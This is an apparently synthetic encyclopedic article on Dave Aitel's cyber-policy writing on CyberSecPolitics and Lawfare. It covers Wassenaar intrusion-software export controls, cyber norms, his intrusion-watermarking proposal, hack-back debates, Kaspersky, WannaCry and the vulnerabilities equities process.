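# Dave Aitel's writing on cyber policy: the CyberSecPolitics blog and Lawfare

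## Dave Aitel, his two outlets and their readers

Dave Aitel is a computer security researcher who has written about cyber policy since at least 2016. Cyber policy covers the laws, treaties and government decisions that affect hacking, such as which tools a company may export, which software flaws an intelligence agency may keep secret, and what states may do inside one another's networks. Aitel came to policy from offensive security, the practice of breaking into computer systems, and he has consistently complained that the people who write the rules do not know how hacking works. He has made this argument on his blog, CyberSecPolitics, and in essays for Lawfare, a site about national security and law.

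### From the NSA to Immunity

Aitel worked as a computer scientist at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, and then joined @stake, a security consultancy. @stake had taken over L0pht Heavy Industries, a Boston hacker group that had testified before Congress about computer security long before the subject attracted wide interest. He founded Immunity in Harlem in the early 2000s and stayed with the company until the end of 2020. Lawfare's biographical page, *Dave Aitel*, describes him as a "veteran offensive-security researcher and engineer".

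Immunity sold software for penetration testing, in which a client pays testers to break into its own network and report what they find. The work depends on vulnerabilities and exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker may be able to use, and an exploit is code or input that turns that flaw into a working attack. A zero-day (hackers write "0day") is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about or has not yet patched. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public and patched, but still open on machines whose owners have not updated them. A flaw can go from zero-day to N-day overnight. Aitel and Geer (2025) write in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that when Microsoft disclosed the ProxyLogon flaws in its Exchange mail server in 2021, defenders raced to patch them while attackers raced to exploit them, and the attackers got ahead.

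Aitel does not think the industry agrees on what these words mean. In March 2016, after a workshop on zero-days at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, he wrote in *The CFR 0day Meeting* that lawyers kept asking him for the industry's accepted definition of "0day", or at least of "vulnerability". He said neither term had one, which is a problem for anyone drafting a regulation.

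Immunity's best-known product was CANVAS, a kit of ready-made exploits for testers. It also sold INNUENDO, a framework for implants, which are programs an intruder leaves on a machine to collect data and receive commands. In *Do you need 0days? What about oxygen?* (2017), Aitel compared INNUENDO to Flame, an espionage program, and said INNUENDO's buyers were typically large banks that wanted to simulate an attack by a state. The company's conference, INFILTRATE, was for people who do this work, but Aitel also advertised it to lawyers on the blog.

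Immunity therefore had money at stake in some of the policies he attacked. The clearest case is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on export controls for arms and dual-use goods, which its members extended to "intrusion software" in 2013. Aitel's checklist of people whom the proposed US rules would catch by accident included a consultant travelling to a customer with a copy of CANVAS. He did not hide his interest, but it is relevant when weighing his arguments.

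Aitel later began writing about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and code and can write and analyse both. He also later worked in machine learning and, from 2024, at the AI company OpenAI.

### CyberSecPolitics

The blog was running by 1 March 2016, when Aitel answered a question from a policy expert about an earlier post on the hacker groups of the 1990s. She had found the post interesting but asked how it was relevant to policy people. He answered that members of those groups had gone on to build things that changed the internet, including Napster and WhatsApp. He published ten posts in the first 24 days of that month. He posts when something annoys him or when there is news, so his pace is very uneven. Of the 27 posts he wrote between 19 July and 28 December 2017, eight appeared in the last thirteen days of July and only one in November.

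He also ran DailyDave, a mailing list hosted by Immunity that is more clearly a place for hackers than the blog is. Material moved between the list and the blog. In March 2016 he proposed on the blog that states secretly mark their intrusions, so that a victim's government could tell a state following agreed rules from a criminal gang. Ten days later he reprinted a short story from DailyDave, *"I am a Chinese operator"*, because he thought it illustrated the idea better than his long, technical post. Its narrator, a hacker for the Chinese army in Shanghai, breaks into a concrete company that supplies US bases and marks the intrusion by hiding agreed numbers in his code.

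In *A slow acceptance*, at the end of 2017, Aitel gave his fullest account of why the blog exists. He wrote that members of the offensive community "found it perplexing that our strategic policy centers were ...". A former official had asked him why he was so worked up about Wassenaar and the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), the US government's procedure for deciding whether to tell a vendor about a vulnerability or keep it for its own use. Aitel replied that he was sick of seeing the country lose to WikiLeaks and other bit players because "we can't figure out where first base is".

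He had two explanations for the failure, and they do not quite fit together. The first was ignorance. The State Department and the Obama White House did not see what signing the Wassenaar controls would do, and "didn't know who to call" even if they had cared. The second was hostility. Officials had agreed to what he called a ban on penetration-testing software without sending even a Facebook message to the American companies that sell it. He took this as a sign of contempt for the technical community and as the root cause of the country's failure to deter attacks. Immunity was one of those companies, so he could know that it had heard nothing. It is harder for an outsider to tell what the officials were thinking, and ignorance alone would also explain their silence.

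An article on deterrence by Susan Hennessey in *Foreign Affairs* prompted the post. Aitel read it as an attempt to get the policy world used to the idea of drastic change, and he was fairly hopeful about it.

### Lawfare

Lawfare is an older and more formal publication. Robert Chesney, Jack Goldsmith and Benjamin Wittes launched it as a blog on 1 September 2010. Chesney is a law professor at the University of Texas at Austin who served on a detention-policy task force in the Obama administration. Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor who headed the Office of Legal Counsel in George W. Bush's Justice Department. Wittes is a former editorial writer for The Washington Post. In *September 11 and the History of Lawfare*, Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes (2021) recall promising to cover "that nebulous zone" where measures to protect the nation meet its laws and legal institutions. The Lawfare Institute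 publishes the site in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

Wittes was still Lawfare's editor in chief in February 2026, according to the notes to the podcast *Are We Going to War in Iran?* (Wittes, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2026). Alan Rozenshtein was its senior editor and research director in July 2025. That month, *Sezaneh Seymour and Brandon Wales on Private-Sector Cyber Operations* (Rozenshtein, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) discussed whether hacking abroad should remain reserved for governments, a question Aitel had raised on Lawfare nine years earlier.

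The contributors are largely law professors, law students and former officials of the Bush and Obama administrations, as The Washington Times' *Lawfare blog* page lists them. Few of them have written an exploit. Aitel has published at least six essays there:

- 19 April 2016, alone: *The Folly of "Naming and Shaming" Iran*, on the US indictment of seven Iranian Revolutionary Guard hackers over a New York dam and disrupted bank websites. Aitel thought that the charges exposed inconsistencies in US policy.
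- 27 May 2016, alone: *Enhancing National Cybersecurity Requires Surrendering the Crypto War*, a reply to Paul Rosenzweig's suggestions for a new national commission on cybersecurity. The "crypto war" is the dispute over government access to encrypted data.
- 10 June 2016, alone: *Cyber Deterrence "At Scale"*, on letters of marque, the commissions with which governments once let private ships attack foreign ones, as a model for licensed private hacking.
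- 18 August 2016, with Matt Tait: *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*.
- 2 August 2021, with Perri Adams, George Perkovich and JD Work: *Responsible Cyber Offense*, on technical rules that states could follow when they hack one another.
- 27 June 2025, with Dan Geer: *AI and Secure Code Generation*, on LLMs that write code and look for flaws in it.

Aitel and Tait also discussed their essay with Wittes on the Lawfare podcast of 27 August 2016, which Jurecic (2016) introduced for the site.

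In *Letters of Marque*, Aitel (2016) explained that he was sending three of the 2016 pieces to the DailyDave list because "Lawfare has a very particular audience" and he wanted the list to see them too. He evidently did not expect the two audiences to overlap much. He also uses the blog to respond to Lawfare articles. In *The Deep Wrong of Kyle on Platform Speech Governance* (2020), he attacked a Lawfare essay by Kyle Langvardt, a First Amendment specialist, on when the government may regulate social media companies' decisions.

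### How he writes

The blog is in the first person and full of jokes. Aitel disbelieved the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky's denials that it had helped Russian intelligence, and compared its successive statements to the excuses of a middle-school pupil who has skipped class. He used team line-ups in the video game Overwatch to explain why hacking strategies go stale. He names the people he disagrees with, and often compliments them while being rude about them. In *UNGGE and Tallinn 2.0 Revisited*, he wrote that Michael Schmitt, the legal scholar behind the Tallinn Manual on how international law applies to cyber operations, has "an IQ of something like 250" and is "dead wrong on this whole thing".

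Aitel judges authors by whether they have done the work. In March 2016 he reviewed a NATO centre's book on cyber norms, the rules of conduct that states are expected to follow in hacking one another. He began by noting that only one author's biography showed any technical background. He called some of the material "pure fantasy", and his entire comment on the last chapter was "Microsoft whinging." His objection was that several contributors assumed online activity has a location, so that a territory's laws apply to it in a simple way. He told them to take five random internet addresses and try to find out where the machines are, and then to have someone explain virtual private networks and content delivery networks, which make a user or website appear to be somewhere else. A lawyer could do both in an afternoon. Although the biographies made him suspicious, he read the chapters and liked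 three of them, at least two of which must, by his own count, have come from authors with no technical background.

Aitel also admired *On Cyber: Towards an Operational Art for Cyber Conflict*, by Greg Conti and David Raymond. After reading it for the second time on Christmas Eve 2017, he reported that he had looked for serious flaws and found only minor ones. "The reason this book works is that resume matters," he wrote. In his view, almost all books in the field are weakened by their authors' lack of experience and rely on newspaper stories that insiders have already discounted as planted leaks. Conti and Raymond, he thought, know both hacking and the military, and they quote Dan Geer, the security researcher who later wrote with Aitel, as easily as Clausewitz. He recommended the book, together with one by Matt Monte, to military teams getting up to speed.

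Aitel's criticisms are more revealing than his praise. He thought the paper tried to avoid offending people in the policy world by pointing to contentious issues without naming anyone who was wrong. He also thought it gave too few concrete examples and, by concentrating on AI and scale, missed the return of the worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Worms had just done enormous damage in the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks. His last complaint was that the paper came close to the hackers' own idea of a cyber weapon but did not mention WikiLeaks. Aitel counts as a weapon anything that "changes the terrain of cyberspace", including a site for publishing leaks.

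Judging a writer by résumé is difficult because readers cannot check an insider's claims. Aitel has noticed only part of this problem. He wrote that the details in popular histories of cyber war are always "at the wrong resolution", because nobody who was really involved will talk until they retire. His own readers lack inside information too. When he tells them that a policy scholar has left out most of what an offensive programme costs, they cannot look at the programme and have to decide how far to trust him.

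Aitel is sometimes wrong. In an August 2017 post, *The Killswitch story feels like bullshit*, he guessed that the British researcher who had stopped WannaCry by registering a web address hidden in its code had been involved with the worm. His evidence was mainly that the man had shunned publicity. In December, Tom Bossert, a White House adviser, said publicly that the country had been lucky that the researcher registered the address. Aitel reported this himself and admitted that he had lost a bet and owed somebody tickets to INFILTRATE.

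Aitel does none of this at Lawfare, where an editor would not have allowed it. His essay on letters of marque contains no jokes. He opens with a senator's speech, quotes Article I of the Constitution, and concedes that neither militias nor letters of marque are "exactly a perfect fit" for hacking. Under the restrictions he lists, licensed companies would work under government oversight, might have to give some kinds of evidence only to US authorities, and could not damage the networks they entered. The United States would have to accept foreign companies entering American networks in the same way.

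Aitel has written in both places about the proposal that states agree not to hack critical infrastructure such as power plants. On the blog, in March 2016, he wrote that the idea was "bullshit" to anyone who had spent 15 years planning break-ins, because a good attacker looks for the system that its owner has not realised is critical. Five years later, Adams, Aitel and colleagues wrote on Lawfare that such norms "often fail to address" the hacker who breaks into a sensitive device only as a stepping stone to another system, and they cited Russian state hackers who had gone through medical equipment. The two objections differ, but both draw on knowledge of how intrusions proceed. The Lawfare article also recommends that attackers choose their stepping stones more carefully, which an official could take into a negotiation.

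### Whom he writes for

Aitel addresses two audiences in his posts. He often speaks directly to people who make policy. He called them "policy-peeps" in a March 2016 post, and in another he suggested that anyone who is "a self-defined 'policy person'" compare the professors who built the atomic bomb with the people who are good at hacking strategy, none of whom, he said, would have a doctorate or a university post. He also urged lawyers who specialise in computer crime to watch a talk from INFILTRATE. At other times he writes to hackers about the policy world. "I attend the policy meetings so you don't have to!" he wrote of the zero-day workshop, and when he disputed Schmitt's view of sovereignty, he assumed that all his readers could build technical scenarios to refute it.

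He also tried to encourage people who belonged to both groups. His last post of 2017, *A Permanent Revolution*, honoured what he called "a new wave of technical cyber policy experts". He said they did not agree with one another, but that the community as a whole was becoming "more technical and more reality focused". He had described an example a month earlier, when he announced that Matt Tait would give the keynote at INFILTRATE. Tait had worked at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, and was by then a fellow at a centre for security and law in Texas. Aitel said he had never met anyone else with both the technical skill and the ability to absorb and explain law and policy.

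JD Work, a co-author of the 2021 Lawfare essay, had a career in intelligence before he taught at the Marine Corps University. At the end of 2021 he wrote a guest post for CyberSecPolitics under his pen name, HostileSpectrum. In *HostileSpectrum's futures* (HostileSpectrum, 2021), he credited the discussion in no small part to Aitel's "very annoying" but helpful efforts to get people to engage with the big questions between technology and policy.

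## Export controls, norms and cyber strategy, 2016 to 2022

### The intrusion-software rule

Aitel's longest quarrel with the policy world began with spyware. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include the United States, Russia and most of the European Union, added "intrusion software" to its export controls. They were aiming at companies that sell governments the means to take over a phone or laptop. Privacy International, a campaign group, lists popular names for such tools, including "state trojans" and "lawful malware", in its statement *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*.

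The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then either takes or alters data or makes another program run instructions from outside, a definition that fits most exploits. They controlled the equipment and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology required to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. In principle, the controls apply to the seller's control console but not to a victim who has spyware on a phone. But a penetration tester's exploit kit also generates and delivers exploits, and "technology" includes written know-how, which researchers send one another every day.

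On 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published the American version for comment as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada and cut back the usual exceptions, according to *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Even Privacy International conceded that the text lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research.

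Aitel wanted the intrusion-software language deleted. Since other people were drafting replacements, he wrote tests for them, as careful programmers do before writing code. *A checklist of scenarios for Wassenaar text judging* describes ordinary work that a good text should not restrict. Kaspersky captures a sample of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and asks researchers in Hungary to help analyse it. An American consultant finds a flaw in a Korean word processor and sends an exploit to a friend in Korea, who will check that it works and talk to the vendor. A Symantec employee describes a vulnerability to a colleague on a work visa, which US law can treat as an export to the colleague's home country. Aitel wrote that the US proposal banned basically all of these. The proposal actually required licences rather than imposing a ban, and it arguably did not cover a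 malware sample on its own.

The list is a good drafting tool, but it tests only for rules that cover too much. A text that controlled nothing would pass every line, because no line describes a spyware company selling to a secret police force. Aitel was open about the fact that he was testing for "unintended capture". He also had a product at stake, since a control on software that delivers exploits bears directly on Immunity's business. In 2019, when defenders were waiting nervously for someone to publish an exploit for BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that a worm could have used, Immunity released a working one to its paying customers, according to OnSecurity's *Addressing worrying aspects many security teams overlook*.

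The Wassenaar members narrowed the text in December 2017. They replaced the vaguer wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", and exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The exemption helped the researchers in Hungary and Korea but did little for the tester travelling with CANVAS, because CANVAS is software, not technology. Aitel wrote in *What is an "Observable Characteristic" in Software Export Control?* (2018): "Adding an exception to a technology control does not fix the software control."

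By then he had joined a technical committee that advises on export controls, and his argument had become more general. An inspector can measure the power an antenna emits, but nobody can measure in the same way whether a program "bypasses" a protection. Software controls therefore end up describing what a product is for, and officials end up relying on its marketing to judge that. Wassenaar's companion control on internet surveillance systems describes a product that collects network traffic, indexes the details, charts links between users and lets an operator search for a particular user. Aitel pointed out that banks now buy products that do all this to detect break-ins, and that the control sets no speed or capacity threshold to distinguish a product used by a bank from one used on a national network.

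The United States finally adopted its rule in October 2021, with a new licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports". Lawyers disagreed about how much the exception helped. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of transactions, while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised* said it authorised exports to most destinations from 7 March 2022. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception* (2022) explains that exporters may not use it for the most heavily sanctioned countries or, with some carve-outs, for government customers in a longer list of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the final version, *Information Security Controls*, in May 2022.

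This is much narrower than requiring a licence for every country except Canada. But the language Aitel wanted deleted remains, and there is still a case for keeping it. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) warned that the spread of offensive tools and skills presents "an expanding set of risks to states", and singled out firms that sell access as a service. JD Work, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote for Lawfare with Aitel that year. Aitel has not offered a measurable characteristic that would separate such a firm's product from a tester's. The US exception depends partly on who the customer is, which may be the closest available substitute, since a seller can check a buyer's identity more easily than a buyer's intentions.

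### Norms and geography

In June 2018 Aitel listed several policy "bugclasses", by analogy with recurring types of software flaw. They included assuming that code has a built-in intent, which was his complaint about Wassenaar, and assuming that data sits in a physical location, his complaint about cyber norms.

In his 2016 review of the NATO centre's book, he had already told its contributors to try locating internet addresses. Early in 2017, he wrote on CyberSecPolitics about what he saw as a better example, the dispute over whether US authorities could demand data that Microsoft held in Ireland. A cloud company can split a file mathematically into two parts, each meaningless without the other, and store them in different countries, so he concluded that "The Data is Nowhere."

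Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, in their chapter of the NATO book, judged cyber operations largely by their effects. An operation must generally destroy property or injure people to count as an "armed attack", which entitles the victim to respond with force. They acknowledged that the precise threshold was unsettled, and that lawyers disagreed over whether data is an "object" that the laws of war protect. Aitel focused on these gaps with two questions that remain unsettled: whether destroying an entire industrial sector over a decade counts as destroying property, and how the law treats the dumping of stolen email.

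Aitel dismissed Russell Buchan's chapter on espionage as "pure fantasy". Buchan argued that a state's sovereignty protects confidential information it keeps on servers abroad, so another state may not break in and take it. Aitel's point about geography does not refute this, because the protection Buchan describes follows the information wherever it goes. The main difficulty with Buchan's argument is that capable states spy on one another all the time and show little sign of thinking the law forbids it.

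Aitel was happier with Toni Erskine and Madeline Carr, who held that the rules governments and companies propose for others are "normative aspirations" and not yet norms. They also suggested that a real norm can be recognised by the need people feel to justify departing from it, but Aitel passed over this test. He preferred to look at conduct, and wrote that "Stuxnet is the acceptable norm". But in the chapter he was reviewing, Schmitt and Vihul wrote that governments may have thought Stuxnet illegal and kept quiet because they preferred a worm to an Israeli air strike on the same plant. Theirs is the better reading, because governments stay silent for too many reasons for their silence to establish a rule.

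Aitel made a stronger case in 2017, when Schmitt and Vihul argued that an operation violates sovereignty if the victim has to replace hard drives. He replied that the FBI already operates against machines hidden by the anonymity network Tor without knowing which country they are in. State practice does matter in international law, but a ruined drive is still in some country, even if the attacker doesn't know which one.

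In March 2018 Aitel challenged the popular idea that hospitals should be off limits to hackers. Intelligence agencies have a serious reason to break into them. An agency with fifty years of birth records from Tehran's hospitals could spot an Iranian officer travelling under an invented name, because the records would contain no such person. But Aitel also observed that an intruder who can spy on a system can wreck it with a few keystrokes, and a hospital that finds one cannot tell whether the aim is to spy or to do damage.

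UN talks on cyber norms collapsed in June 2017, which fit Aitel's argument, but diplomats kept going. In *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?*, Nye (2018) expected a long process in which like-minded states agree first and others join later. ICT4Peace's *The Year That Cyber Peace Became Non-Binding* described a wave of norms from the G7, the G20 and others. A UN group of experts reached agreement again in May 2021. That summer, governments publicly blamed China for the hack of Microsoft's Exchange mail server without explaining exactly what warranted the rebuke, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) called this a missed chance to test norms that China had endorsed. Aitel had called such efforts "doomed to failure"; the texts have survived, but governments have been slow to use them.

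Aitel did not give up on norms. *Active Cyber Defense* (Herpig, 2023), a paper on rules for operations that disrupt attackers, lists him among its contributors.

### "I am a Chinese operator"

Aitel himself proposed that states secretly mark their intrusions, for emergencies such as the discovery of an intruder's program on a server at a nuclear power station. In *A technical scheme for "watermarking" intrusions*, he suggested that participating states hide a cryptographic signature in their tools. An exploit is often too small to hold a signature, so he also described a lighter version of the scheme, which the short story *"I am a Chinese operator"* illustrates.

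The narrator's unit keeps a secret list of a few million 32-bit numbers on a laptop that has never been connected to a network and is stored in a safe. He takes three numbers from the list and uses one as filler in his exploit, one as the key that scrambles the exploit's code, and one in the small program that runs once the exploit has worked. Code like this is full of arbitrary numbers, so his do not stand out. He records the three numbers to avoid reusing them, then uses the exploit against three people at the concrete company. One attempt succeeds, and a security firm catches another and describes it in a report.

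Later an official at the US Department of Homeland Security runs every interesting constant in that report, forwards and backwards, through an "oracle" that checks it against the list. The official can say only that the intruders are "CLAIMING to follow our norms process", not whether they are Chinese or Russian. The anonymity depends on having many members, because if only two states belong, a match identifies the other one.

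A 32-bit number can take 2^32 values, about 4.29 billion. If the list holds 4 million of them, a random number has about a 1 in 1,070 chance of being on it. Aitel's rule requires three matches, and three random numbers would all match about once in 1.2 billion tries.

But the official checks far more than three numbers. If the constants behave like random numbers, a report containing 100 of them, read forwards and backwards, gives 200 chances of a match. The risk of at least one accidental match is then about 17 per cent, and the risk of three or more is roughly 1 in 1,100. With 1,000 constants, the risk of three or more rises to about 29 per cent. The analyst therefore has to be selective about what to test, or the states have to share a shorter list.

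A genuine match proves only that someone had numbers from the list. The narrator's employers will fire him if he passes the company's email to a friend in construction, but nothing in his code shows whether he obeyed. A state could mark an operation that breaks the rules, and a thief with a copy of the list could mark a bank robbery. A missing mark does not prove guilt either, because investigators may have recovered only part of the intrusion. Aitel left the handling of keys and challenges to a later paper. He linked to the proposal again in March 2018, after Russian hackers had tried to make their attack on the Winter Olympics look like North Korea's work, but no government has publicly adopted it.

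### Strategy and its costs

In January 2017 Aitel reviewed Jason Healey's strategy paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Healey argued that attackers have the easier job and that US policy should favour defence. Aitel replied that an attacker who is caught once can lose an entire set of tools, and that the NSA writes implants for hard-drive controllers because it is at a disadvantage. He wanted the country to start with what it controlled, by abandoning email, Microsoft Office, Windows and the older internet protocol, IPv4.

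He was more persuasive about single points of failure. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai, a program that had taken over huge numbers of cameras and video recorders, to flood Dyn, a company whose servers translate website names into addresses, and large parts of the web became unreachable. In *The Anagram of Offense* (December 2017), Aitel concluded that too much depended on one company running an obsolete protocol, while many regulators had concluded that the devices needed to be safer. He thought rules for devices might do harm. If every device must accept signed updates, a small and badly defended manufacturer can send code to all of its customers' machines, and so can anyone who breaks into the manufacturer.

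But the attackers used the cameras to carry out the attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing 5G Networks* cites it as evidence that connected devices are themselves a threat, and a sturdier naming system would not have protected the attackers' next target. Aitel's alternative was also more intrusive than the rules he disliked. In May 2018, after the FBI seized a domain that controlled VPNFilter, a network of infected routers, he wanted the Department of Homeland Security to have authority to enter such devices worldwide without their owners' permission. A ban on default passwords is a small imposition by comparison. Britain introduced one for consumer devices in April 2024, and the European Union adopted its Cyber Resilience Act the same year.

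Earlier in December 2017, in *A Better Norm for Enforced Backdoors*, Aitel argued that a public-private partnership should mean shared risk, but that no government that forces a company to build a backdoor would insure it against the losses. He called demands for backdoors "financial hacks" that tax companies for research the state does not want to fund. That July he had proposed an annual quota, possibly public, on the number of products US agencies may intercept in transit and tamper with.

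Outsiders could not check compliance with a quota on secret operations, and compensating the company does not help customers whose data a backdoor exposes. Insurance might even make companies more willing to agree to backdoors. The United States adopted neither idea. In February 2025, after press reports of a secret government order for access, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from users in Britain, and the company and its customers bore the consequences.

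*Our Top Priority for US Cyber Policy* (November 2020) contains Aitel's most practical proposal, an American copy of the Industry 100 scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. As he described it, private-sector specialists would give the government 20 per cent of their time, and the government would hold their security clearances. The specialists would get experience they could not get elsewhere, and the government would get recruits and contacts. The obvious problem is divided loyalty, because an engineer who reads secret reports for the government then returns to a firm with rivals and products to sell. The United States chose a looser arrangement in August 2021, when its civilian cyber agency set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to share information and plan with companies.

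In May 2020 the blog published *The Case for Cyber Letters of Marque* by the Cyber Lunarium Commission, whose members said they "moonlight" in cyber policy. Aitel had supported licensed private hacking on Lawfare in 2016, but the details of this proposal were the commission's. Congress would license specialist firms to hack foreign targets such as the Islamic State group. The firms would be immune from prosecution at home, and the United States would refuse to extradite them, but they would operate at their own risk abroad. Because copied files usually lack the resale value of a captured ship, payment would mostly come from agencies such as the NSA. The commission pointed to the success of access-as-a-service companies, including the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group. This is the trade that DeSombre and colleagues wanted to counter.

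Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* gives the usual objections that private retaliation may hit an innocent third party's machine, damage connected networks or provoke another attack. Government oversight might reduce the first two risks but would do less to prevent escalation. *Hacking back unpacked* (Soesanto, 2021) reports Fabian Reinhard's argument that arming companies would set off an arms race. The promise not to extradite is even harder to defend, because Washington has complained for years that Russia shelters its own hackers in the same way. *On Hacking Back* (Schneier, November 2025) quotes an assessment that even some private self-defence measures were in "a legal gray area" and needed amendments to the law.

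In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Lennart Maschmeyer and Myriam Dunn Cavelty argued that cyber operations there were too slow, too weak or too volatile to provide significant strategic value. In notes that Computer Newsletter Attack (2022) linked to in July, Aitel replied that "significant strategic value" had no clear definition, and that observers were seeing "integrated cyber operations", not the end of cyberwar. The lack of a clear definition is equally a problem for claims that the value is large. Aitel's blog posts from 2019, 2021 and 2022 were not available to compare with these notes.

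### Two guesses from 2017

Much of the evidence in Aitel's field is secret, so he often has to infer. In July 2017 US officials were warning against Kaspersky without publishing their reasons. Aitel reasoned that intelligence agencies would not have such senior people speak so strongly over a vague worry about Russian software. He concluded that Kaspersky had taken part in a specific operation, and that consultants would have to advise American clients to drop its products.

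In October he listed the evidence the United States "likely" had: Israeli recordings from inside Kaspersky's headquarters, data from decoy machines, and human sources. He admitted he had no inside information, and much of the list is what he would have done himself, so it sounds more solid than it is. He wrote then that the "tea leaves" spelled out the answer in Cyrillic. Two months later he complained that the United States torments people and companies accused of hacking on the basis of "tea-leaf reading", and he counted Kaspersky among them.

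Aitel's advice to customers held up better than his theory about Kaspersky. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky software in the United States and put Kaspersky companies on its trade blacklist, and the Treasury sanctioned twelve executives. Aitel had called both kinds of measure unworkable in March 2018, when Andrew Grotto surveyed them on Lawfare. He expected Treasury sanctions to expose intelligence sources, but officials imposed them without doing so. Officials based the ban largely on what the Russian government could make the company do, so the operation Aitel inferred remains unproven. Kaspersky denies wrongdoing.

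He did worse with Marcus Hutchins, the researcher in his lost bet over WannaCry. When US agents arrested Hutchins in August 2017, Aitel speculated that he had panicked when the worm hit British hospitals and only pretended to discover an off switch he already knew about. Prosecutors charged Hutchins over Kronos, unrelated banking malware, but never over WannaCry, and no evidence has emerged that he had any part in the worm. He pleaded guilty to two counts in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release. His past with Kronos gave him a reason to avoid reporters, though many people who have done nothing wrong also have reasons to avoid them.

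## The dispute over government-held software flaws, 2016 to 2020

WannaCry, the worm that Hutchins stopped, spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had found years earlier and kept for its own use. Officials decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret through the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), in which "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a decision. Aitel began criticizing the VEP about a year before the worm appeared, and he was still proposing changes to it in 2020.

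### How the VEP worked in 2016

*Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schwartz and Knake, 2016) traces the process to a directive that George W. Bush signed in January 2008. A working group of intelligence, military and civilian agencies then wrote the rules, which date from February 2010. An agency that found or bought a flaw not yet publicly known had to notify a secretariat run by the NSA's defensive arm. The secretariat told the other agencies, whose experts tried to agree on whether to tell the vendor. An Equities Review Board decided by majority vote, and an agency that lost could appeal.

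The process soon fell into disuse. In April 2014, Bloomberg News alleged that the NSA had known about and exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The NSA denied this. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, responded by publishing the questions he would ask before letting an agency keep a flaw secret. They included how widely people use the software, how badly the government needs the intelligence, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether an agency could use it briefly and then disclose it. Daniel said the process leaned towards disclosure but had "no hard and fast rules".

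Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, wanted an executive order to make the process binding. They also wanted the government to publish annual totals, regularly review every flaw it kept, and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge instead of the NSA. They wanted agencies to buy flaws only with exclusive rights, including the right to tell the vendor.

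Aitel answered them on his blog in June 2016, focusing on the exclusive rights. He argued that these cost more and that some sellers would go to other buyers. The government would then have to control whom else they sold to, which he thought would be even more intrusive and expensive than the proposed Wassenaar rules. He added that the government had no budget to pay researchers for reporting flaws in all the world's software, as a bug bounty would. He was probably right about the price, since a seller who can sell only once will charge more. But without exclusivity the United States may pay for a flaw that the seller has also sold to a rival, which worried Schwartz and Knake.

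That August, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of NSA hacking tools. Jurecic noted that it contained several zero-days, and Aitel and Tait discussed it on their Lawfare podcast. Some of the tools attacked firewalls (devices that screen traffic entering a network) made by the American companies Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Strangers could now use these tools against American customers. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey (2016) concluded that under the government's own policy the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" the flaws to the three companies.

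### Aitel and Tait's case

Aitel and Tait published their Lawfare essay in the week of the leak. According to Fortune (2016), civil liberties groups were then asking the government to review every flaw individually, publish regular reports and disclose everything after a short time. Aitel and Tait thought the existing process was a public-relations exercise that harmed American spying, and that these reforms would make it worse.

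They argued that telling a vendor about one flaw at a time barely improves its software, because it does little to stop hackers finding others. They knew of no vendor that had rewritten large amounts of code because a government reported a bug. GCHQ had reported two flaws in the Firefox browser, yet Firefox still managed memory unsafely and did not run in a "sandbox", which confines an intruder who gets in. They thought that reporting hundreds of flaws at once might do more. This is a reasonable point about Firefox's general quality, but a hospital with a Cisco firewall in August 2016 needed a patch for one particular flaw.

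Disclosing a flaw protects Americans only if someone hostile has it or will find it. Aitel and Tait wrote that there was "no clear evidence" of overlap between the zero-days that Russia and China used and those that American agencies held. Hardly anyone had tried to measure the overlap by 2016, and the stockpiles were secret, so the lack of evidence did little to settle the question.

Their argument about what a patch can reveal was stronger. Suppose the NSA has used a flaw to enter a Russian ministry that records all its network traffic. It later tells Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft releases a patch and a signature, a pattern that security products use to recognise the attack. Russian analysts search the old recordings for the pattern, find the break-in and trace it to the implant. They may then find the same implant on other machines, and the NSA may not realise which ones it has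 lost until far too late. This can happen only if an agency has already used the flaw and the analysts can read the recorded traffic, so it is no reason to keep a flaw secret if nobody has used it.

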